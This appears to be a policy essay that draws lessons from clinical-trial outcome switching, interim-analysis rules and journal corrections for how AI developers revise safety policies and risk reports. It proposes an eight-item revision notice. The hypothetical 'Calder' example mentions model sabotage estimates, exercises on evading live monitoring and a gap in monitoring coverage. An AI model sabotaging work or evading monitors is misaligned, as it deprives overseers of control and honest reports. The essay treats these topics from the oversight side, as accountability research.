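The published reports of the 67 trials left out 19 of the 97 registered primary outcomes and 367 of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without labelling them as new. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials with an undeclared discrepancy.

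| Journal | Trials checked | Outcomes silently added, per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |

The two journals that published no letters had the fewest silent additions per trial. A reader who judged the journals by their published corrections would still have overrated these two, and would have thought worse of The Lancet for being more open. The Lancet was slow, however, taking an average of 150 days to print a letter.

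All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers, but the New England Journal's editors told the COMPare team that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". They added that readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the team one to seven hours per trial. Both the New England Journal and JAMA said they lacked space for every planned outcome. Yet trial authors had added almost as many outcomes as they dropped (365 against 386).

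The New England Journal also gave reporters a list of six errors it said the COMPare team had made about one trial. The team said the editors were wrong on all six and had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. Editors at Annals warned readers not to rely on COMPare, though the journal later began requiring authors to submit their protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned. Only one of the 58 trials, published in the BMJ, received a formal correction to its outcomes.

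Goldacre and colleagues held themselves to the same standard. They posted every coding sheet online, acknowledged two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they had reported, and declared two outcomes they had added to their own plan.

In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyzed replies from the 20 trial teams that responded to the published letters, and found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all of them. Some objections deserve more sympathy. One team protested that COMPare had counted the same symptoms, measured at several times, as separate outcomes, which accounted for 21 of the additions. Multiple time points give authors more results to choose from, but 21 such additions are less troubling than 21 new measures. COMPare also didn't judge whether the changes altered any trial's conclusion, so its totals measure undisclosed changes rather than misleading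 results.

Another team argued that it had settled its outcomes before anyone unlocked the data. If so, it could not have chosen them to fit the results, which is what readers most want to know. This was a good defense, but the team should have published it with the trial, because readers of the original paper could not have known that the outcomes had changed.

### Newer measurements

Researchers can edit their registry entries, so a registered plan can also change. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, examined the full registry history of 1,746 randomized trials at German university medical centers and compared 292 of them with their published papers. Of those 292 trials, 161 (55%) had changed a primary outcome at some point, and 67 (23%) had made a major change, such as dropping one. Only two of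 the papers on those 161 trials mentioned a change.

In 14% of the sample, the latest registry entry matched the paper and the change was visible only in older versions of the entry. Of all 1,746 trials, 36 had a major change to their registry entry after the results were published. Some of these changes may have been tidying up, but anyone who later compared the entry with the paper could have found a match that didn't exist when the trial began. Comparing entries with papers required judgment, and the reviewers' initial agreement was only moderate, partly because it was unclear in some papers which outcome was primary.

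*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* combined 70 earlier investigations of primary outcomes, covering more than 6,000 studies. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and found no sign that the rate varied with an investigation's publication date. Many of the investigations didn't record whether authors had disclosed the change, so some of these discrepancies may have been proper.

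Studies of single fields report widely varying rates of changed primary outcomes. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found major discrepancies in 27% of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals, most often in the timing of the measurement. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (2026) found high-impact changes to primary outcomes in 26 of 54 trials (48%). Their definitions differ too much to conclude that outcome switching is becoming more common.

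The direction of the changes is more worrying than their number. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that in stroke trials, authors tended to omit outcomes with negative findings and add ones with positive findings, a pattern that would not be expected if the changes were made honestly.

Making the plan available isn't enough to stop this. In one experiment, journals sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, and it made no detectable difference. *Discrepancy review* describes a more direct approach, in which one reviewer is assigned to compare the paper with its registration, but so far this approach has been tested only in a feasibility study.

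### Looking at the data more than once

A team can also mislead itself with the right outcome by repeatedly checking whether the result is significant. Suppose it tests a useless drug five times, each time after adding another fifth of the patients, and stops as soon as a test is significant at the 5% level. Five independent tests would give at least one false positive 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). But each look includes all the patients from earlier looks, so the results are correlated. The correlation between looks i and j, where i is the earlier look, is √(i ÷ j), which is 0.89 for the fourth and fifth. Pocock (1978) calculated in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* that, with this overlap, the chance of a false positive is 14%.

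That is still almost three times the stated 5%. The chance rises to 19% with ten looks and 37% with a hundred. Someone who never stops looking is certain to find a "significant" result eventually.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated trial of a treatment with no effect. When each group had 143 patients, 45 had done well in one and 29 in the other. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the treatment does nothing, was 0.042, just under the usual limit of 0.05. By the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger and the p-value had risen to 0.212.

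Researchers can look at trial data early without raising the false-positive rate if they set stricter limits in advance. In a group-sequential design, they fix the number of looks and the threshold that the p-value must fall below at each one. The table gives three common sets of limits, named after the statisticians who proposed them, for five equally spaced looks.

| Look | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
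|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

All three keep the overall chance of a false positive at about 5%. Pocock's limits make it easiest to stop early, but a p-value of 0.03 at the end of the trial would not count as significant. O'Brien and Fleming's limits are almost impossible to meet at the first look and close to the ordinary limit at the last. A newer method, alpha spending, lets researchers vary the timing of the looks, as long as they decide beforehand how much of the 5% they may use by the time they have a given fraction of the planned data.

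A Brazilian trial used this method to test a procedure for removing blood clots from stroke patients. The researchers planned to check the results after a quarter, half and three quarters of 690 patients. At the first check, after 174 patients, the p-value was 0.004, below the stopping limit of 0.0125, so they stopped enrolling. By then 221 patients had joined, and including them all in the final analysis barely changed the estimated benefit.

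### Who sees the results first

Somebody has to look at the results during a trial, because the treatment may be harming people. But if the sponsor (the company or institution behind the trial) could see them, it could switch to whichever outcome measure looked favorable. Doctors who heard that one treatment was doing better might also stop sending patients to the other.

Large trials therefore often have an independent monitoring board review the interim results. Its members play no part in designing, running or analyzing the trial. The board can see how each group is doing and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, usually without giving the sponsor the figures. The sponsor can then amend the trial without knowing which changes would help its product.

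Ciolino and colleagues stress that the board should treat the statistical limits as guidance rather than binding rules. A board might continue a trial past a limit if, for example, there were still too little data on side effects. It may also recommend stopping a trial because it is unlikely to succeed. An American trial of intensive blood sugar control after a stroke stopped for this reason after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. At that point, 20.5% of the intensive group and 21.6% of the standard group had done well.

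### Replacing a paper that was honestly wrong

A journal can correct a minor mistake in a published paper or retract the whole paper, but neither suits an honest error that affects the entire analysis, such as a coding mistake that swapped two groups of patients. A correction would have to change nearly every number, and a retraction would discard sound data and make the authors look dishonest.

Some journals now retract a paper with a serious error and publish a corrected version in its place. *Research Misconduct and Medical Journals* explains how JAMA's editors decide when to do this. If the error changes the size or direction of the main results, a simple correction usually isn't enough. The editors then ask, often with help from peer reviewers, whether the underlying science is still valid and whether they would have published the paper with its new conclusion. If both answers are yes,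 they publish the new version with a letter explaining what went wrong, and mark the original as retracted and replaced. Otherwise they retract the paper without replacing it.

The condition that the corrected paper would still have been published is questionable. A corrected paper that finds no effect may be less exciting, but it is just as useful to people who relied on the old one. Authors who expect to lose the publication also have less reason to report the error.

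Before a journal knows whether a paper is reliable, it can publish an expression of concern, which tells readers that the paper is in doubt without prejudging the outcome. *La retractación de artículos científicos* (2026), a Spanish-language editorial, describes this as part of the medical editors' guidelines, along with replacing papers that contain honest errors.

Evidence on how these practices work is patchy. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* reviewed retractions for data errors, excluding those explicitly identified as misconduct. It found that authors started the retraction in 40% of cases, although 31% of the notices didn't identify who did. Promised replacements can fail to appear. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* identified nine COVID-19 papers whose retraction notices gave updating as the reason, and none had a replacement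 by December 19, 2020. Most were preprints, which authors post without a journal's review, and some authors may have needed more time.

Citation records suggest that scientists forgive colleagues who report their own errors, but reporting them can still be unpleasant. In *Opening the black box of article retractions*, some authors who had retracted work over data errors praised their journal for letting them resubmit. Others said colleagues had called them self-saboteurs. Some swore never to ask for a retraction again, and one now tells students never to admit errors. The journal's attitude strongly influenced how authors felt about retracting.

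An AI developer could also replace a published report. Anthropic could have done this with its February risk report once it learned that some of its weapons filters had been off. Readers who open that report would then find the corrected rating and the reason for it there, instead of in a later report.

### What AI developers could adopt

The most useful practice to copy is deciding, before seeing a test's results, how the test may change. Some trials have an adaptive design that allows certain changes under rules set at the start, and authors report these separately from unplanned ones. AI developers can foresee many of the changes they will need. For instance, they know that models will eventually get nearly every question right on a given test, so they could name the replacement test in advance, along with the score at which they will switch to it.

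Unplanned changes will still happen, and the developer can record what its staff knew when they made them. When Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in July 2026, readers would have learned a lot from a note on whether the people who chose the wording had seen the latest estimate of the speedup. A large company should be able to have someone without access to those figures draft the definition. An outside evaluator could also withhold the results until the wording was final, as a monitoring board does in a trial.

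Reporting the original outcome beside the new one, as METR did with its time horizons, would be even easier. COMPare's researchers did not object when authors changed an outcome and disclosed the change.

Developers should also count how many times they run a test. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 5% of the time. If the developer runs it five times on fresh questions and reports only the most reassuring result, the chance of wrongly clearing the model rises to 23%. This is higher than the 14% for repeated looks because the five runs share no data.

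Copying the strict early limits for signs of danger would be a mistake, though. Trials need very strong evidence to stop early for a benefit, since a lucky result could put a useless drug on the market, but monitoring boards usually accept weaker evidence of harm. For an AI model, the claim that it is safe should have to meet the strict limits, while weaker evidence of danger should be enough to prompt an investigation.

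### Where the comparison breaks down

A trial has a planned number of patients, so researchers know when they have half the data and can set a limit to match. Many AI evaluations have no fixed end. The developer keeps testing new versions with new tools, so there is no total from which to calculate a fraction. The developer could fix a number of runs for each release, but the count would restart with the next model.

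Most AI evaluations also lack a control group. In the trial with too few deaths, the board could look at the total number of deaths without learning which treatment was ahead. When a developer tests a single model for a dangerous ability, anyone who sees the score has seen the result. The engineers often need that score to improve the model or its safeguards, so the developer can keep it from some staff but not from everyone. METR's randomized trial of coding tools had a comparison group, but it measured productivity rather than dangerous abilities.

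The biggest gap is the lack of an independent registry. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, which is better than deleting them, but it controls the archive and decides what goes into it. A developer could instead deposit its planned tests and thresholds with an outside body before training ends, and keep them sealed if publishing them would help rivals or attackers. The German trials suggest that such a registry should display the original entry next to the current one, because hardly any authors mention their changes and few readers will search old versions for them.

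## What a revision notice has to say

An independent registry would preserve a developer's old wording, but readers would still need to know why it changed. California already requires developers to give a reason, New York will from January 2027, and the European Union asks for one in a voluntary code. All three let the developer decide most of what the explanation includes.

### The legal minimum

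California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its rules apply to companies that train the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. The text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish a "frontier AI framework", the law's term for a scaling policy. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't define "material" or specify what a justification must contain, so a developer could probably comply with a paragraph that doesn't quote the old wording.

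SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The ban is broader than the 30-day rule because it covers ratings in risk reports as well as the wording of a framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly published "very low" has therefore not broken the law if the rating turns out to be wrong, and SB 53 doesn't expressly require it to correct the rating. Repeating the rating after discovering the error would be harder to defend. No court appears to have interpreted either provision yet.

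A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. This gives a company about to miss one of its requirements a reason to change it first. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

The 30-day rule may not even cover the best-known policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks", and GovAI notes that it has published one. If California regulates that framework instead, Anthropic could rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy without having to justify the change to the state. Anthropic did explain the February 2026 rewrite, but the law may not have required it to.

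The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same words, including the same 30-day limit and ban on false statements, but allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The governor signed its final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act also creates an office that can write further rules on what developers must publish, so New York could specify the contents of a revision notice without passing another law.

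The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for more. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

| | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Documents covered | Framework | Framework, and a report on each model |
| What the developer must explain | "A justification" for a material change | How and why the document changed, with a version number and date |
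| Who receives it | The public, within 30 days | The EU's AI Office, within five business days |
| Regular review | Yearly | Yearly for the framework, and every six months for reports on the most capable models |

Under the Code, a developer must also update a model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples of what could undermine the argument include new tools, a near miss involving a similar model, better testing methods, and the occurrence of a condition the developer had listed in advance. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires updating the report, it must finish the report update before putting the changed model on the market.

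The public may see little of this, because the Code requires published summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to demand information or recall models was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

### The FTC's questions

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can examine safety claims without an AI law because it already polices unfair and deceptive business practices. On September 30, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. Curi (2026) then reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had sent them subpoenas.

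Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) reports, based on one person familiar with the inquiry, that each FTC demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that on October 26, the day Anthropic pitched its share offering, the FTC also demanded testimony from the company's executives.

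The FTC's request for marketing materials matters most for revisions. Investigators could use those materials and the incident records to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew at the time. It isn't clear from the public accounts which claims the FTC doubts, and it may find nothing wrong. But a safety claim usually appears in more than one place, so a company that corrects its risk report and leaves the old claim on a product page is still making that claim.

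### Intelligence estimates and climate reports

Some public bodies have long had to explain changes in their judgments. Intelligence Community Directive 203, last substantially revised in 2015, requires analysts at American intelligence agencies to say whether a major judgment agrees with what they published before, departs from it, or is their first on the subject. If it departs, they must explain what new information or reasoning led to the change. The explanation can be short but should not be boilerplate.

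"Different reasoning" is a useful category because AI developers seldom admit to changing their minds about old evidence. Readers should respond differently to that than to a new incident. If staff only thought harder about the same evidence, readers may want to know why staff didn't do so the first time.

In 2005, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007, they judged with high confidence that it had halted its weapons program in 2003. The public version of the 2007 estimate ended with a table that set the old judgments beside the new ones, so nobody had to search for the change. But a footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" to exclude the uranium enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian, and critics complained that many readers took the headline to mean that the danger had passed. A revision notice should put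 any definition that affects its conclusion next to that conclusion.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted its rules after an embarrassment over a 2007 report, in which it said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine interview. When an Indian government paper questioned the prediction in November 2009, the IPCC's chairman dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". In January 2010, almost three years after publishing the claim, the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence.

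The error protocol that the IPCC adopted in 2011 covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote the report. New research and differences of opinion among experts have to wait for the next report. This is the same as the difference between a correction and an update, so a reader who sees an erratum knows that the IPCC accepts it made a mistake.

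AI developers could adopt that distinction, but they couldn't wait as long, because the IPCC's main reports come out years apart and a model can change in weeks. Unlike either body, they also face a temptation to write explanations that calm readers, because doing so may help them sell a product.

### What current changelogs leave out

AI developers already use some of the necessary tools. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the frameworks of five American developers. It listed version numbers for the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks, but only a date for xAI's. METR (2025) has published a template framework, based on the EU Code, with a separate changelog section.

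Anthropic's record is the easiest to study because the company publishes so much of it. Its best changelog entry, for version 3.4, lists five changes and gives reasons for the most important one. The entry for version 3.0, the largest revision, has just two sentences, which describe the update as a comprehensive rewrite and link to a post. The post gives reasons, but readers have to compare the two policies to find out what happened to a particular sentence. A table of old commitments and their replacements would be more useful than a marked-up copy, which might not help much because nearly every line would be marked.

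GovAI made such a comparison and found that the new version had dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with its references to cyber operations, without explanation. GovAI guessed that Anthropic no longer thought these risks were likely to be catastrophic. That may well be right, but outsiders shouldn't have to guess why a safety policy no longer covers nuclear risks.

GovAI also added a paragraph to its own article, with a note giving the date and subject of what it added. That note is enough for a change like this, but it would not be enough if GovAI had changed its verdict.

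Revision notices can also mislabel changes. On its public update page, Anthropic called versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.1 "minor", though together they dropped a promise, narrowed a security standard and settled the meaning of the research threshold. Each change may have been sensible, but most readers use the label to decide whether to read further, so a wrong label does more damage than a vague explanation.

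Anthropic also does more than its own rules require. It promises to record what changed in each new version of the policy, but not why. It keeps old versions online but doesn't promise to, so readers have no guarantee that the archive will stay available.

### Eight items for a notice

A notice should start with the old and new wording side by side, as in the Iran estimate, and list any other pages that repeat the old claim. The developer should then state the kind of revision. If a change has two causes, such as an error and a new model, the developer should say how much each contributed.

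The third item is what the developer learned and when. The notice needs at least two dates, when staff found out and when the company published, because the gap between them is the best measure of whether the company delayed publishing bad news. If the revision changes a threshold, the developer should also say whether the people who chose the new wording had seen the latest results, as trial researchers do when they change an outcome. The fourth item is who found the problem. In the experiments on scientists, this affected their reputations less than how they responded, but it helps readers judge whether the developer's own checks work.

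The fifth item is the result under the old standard, which takes almost no work to include because the developer usually already has the old score.

The notice should then name any past decisions that relied on the old claim. Anthropic's risk reports partly do this, because they must include a review of certain past decisions and any departures from the safeguards in the last report, but they don't have to state whether the previous rating was right.

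A developer should then say what would make it revise the claim again. In a safety case, an indicator with a trigger serves this purpose, and the EU Code has a similar list of conditions. If one of these conditions is later met and no revision follows, readers can ask why without needing inside information.

The last item is comment from an outside reviewer, in their own words. The notice should state what the reviewer saw, because agreement from someone who read only the notice is worth very little. If nobody outside has looked at the change, the developer should say so.

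### An example

Suppose a developer called Calder estimates in March a 1% chance that its models will seriously sabotage its work within a year. In September it raises the estimate to 3% and rewrites the capability threshold at which a person must approve every change a model makes to the company's code.

| Item | Calder's notice |
|---|---|
| Old and new wording | The estimate was 1% and is now 3%. The threshold was passing half of our 40 sabotage exercises. It is now passing half of the 25 that require evading live monitoring. |
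| Kind of revision | Of the two-point rise, 0.5 points are a correction and 1.5 are an update. The threshold change is a redefinition. |
| What we learned, and when | On August 12, we learned that our monitoring had missed a fifth of internal use since January. On September 3, our new model passed 22 of the 40 exercises. The staff who rewrote the threshold had seen that score. |
| Who found it | One of our engineers found the monitoring gap. An outside evaluator pointed out that a model could pass 15 of the exercises without hiding anything. |
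| Result under the old standard | The new model crosses the old threshold (22 of 40, or 55%) and not the new one (9 of 25, or 36%). We will apply the old threshold to this model. |
| Past decisions affected | In April, we let an older model work overnight without supervision. If we had known about the gap, we would have waited. |
| What would prompt another change | Any confirmed sabotage attempt, or a model that passes 13 of the 25 exercises. |
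| Outside comment | The evaluator saw all the scores. It agrees with 3%, but thinks the 15 exercises gave useful early warning and that we should have kept them. |

Calder split the rise by re-estimating the risk from its March models with the monitoring gap included. That gave 1.5%, so half a percentage point of the rise was already there in March and Calder had missed it. The new model accounts for the rest.

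Without the notice, Calder could have written, "We have raised our risk estimate to reflect our latest model and clarified one of our thresholds." A lawyer could defend that sentence, but readers would think the March estimate had been right and would not know that the "clarification" decided whether the new model needed closer supervision. The sentence might also nearly satisfy California's 30-day rule, which applies to the threshold but not to an estimate in a risk report.

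Verbal ratings would have hidden even more. In Directive 203, "almost no chance" covers 1% to 5%, so the risk could triple without changing the label.

The notice doesn't prove that Calder is honest, since Calder might have rewritten the threshold because of the score and used the evaluator's criticism as an excuse. But Calder has given up the benefit of the change for the model in question and printed an objection from the evaluator whose criticism it relied on. Outsiders can also check some of Calder's account, for example by asking the evaluator when it first complained about the exercises.

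### Legal exposure

A company's lawyers will probably object that a notice labeled "correction" is a signed admission. The concern is serious while the FTC is collecting documents. In American courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety repair as proof of earlier negligence, but that rule covers the repair more clearly than it covers a written account of what went wrong.

Silence also carries legal risks. SB 53 protects statements that were reasonable when a developer made them, and a dated record of what staff knew is good evidence that they were. Without one, the developer has to reconstruct what its staff knew from old messages years later. The protection weakens each time the developer repeats a claim its staff know is wrong. Securities law gives companies with public investors another reason to correct factual errors promptly.

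Lawmakers could reduce the conflict. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a state could apply the same rule to corrections made promptly. The protection should cover only the notice itself, because a law that also excused the underlying error would reward developers for publishing carelessly and correcting later.

### Security and competitors

A notice could help attackers if it described exactly how someone got past a filter. Calder's notice doesn't need that detail. It says that monitoring missed a fifth of internal use, but not which systems it missed or how to reach them. If publishing even this would be dangerous before the repair is finished, Calder could tell a regulator first and publish afterward, giving the dates of both.

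California's redaction rules offer a reasonable pattern for revision notices. A developer that removes something from a required document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. Readers can't check the removed text, but it is preserved in case someone later has the authority to inspect it.

The argument about competitors is about both secrets and fairness. The concern about secrets is easier to address, because a notice can report a test result without explaining how the developer trained the model. But some results would inform rivals even without the method. For example, they would learn what is achievable from Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research.

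A developer that publishes every error may unfairly look worse than one that publishes none, and customers may not reward its candor. It can do little about this alone. A common format would help by making missing entries easy to notice. New York's new office has the power to require such a format, and a rule that applied to every large developer would remove most of the disadvantage of disclosing errors first.

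### Too many notices to read

Requiring all eight items for every edit would be unreasonable. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter said they assumed its rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each updated one model report every six months, that would make 30 updates a year, not counting incidents and framework changes. Regulators and specialist journalists could keep up with 30, but hardly with several hundred.

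Developers therefore need a simpler kind of notice for small edits, and a rule for which edits qualify, since a company will be tempted to call an awkward change minor. A workable rule would require a full notice if the change alters a published rating, weakens or removes a promise, or would give any existing model a different result. Any other change could be recorded in a dated line in the changelog.

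Under that rule, none of the three Anthropic revisions called "minor" would have qualified for the lower tier. Version 2.1 dropped a promise and version 2.2 weakened one. Version 3.1 comes closest to qualifying, because Anthropic thought it was only clarifying what it had always meant. But Anthropic ruled out a reading under which its Mythos model was, by its own estimate, over the threshold.

Directive 203 doesn't require analysts to confirm in every daily report that nothing has changed, and a developer could likewise skip the revision notice when a rating stays the same. The developer should still say in a sentence what it checked, so that readers know someone re-examined the rating.
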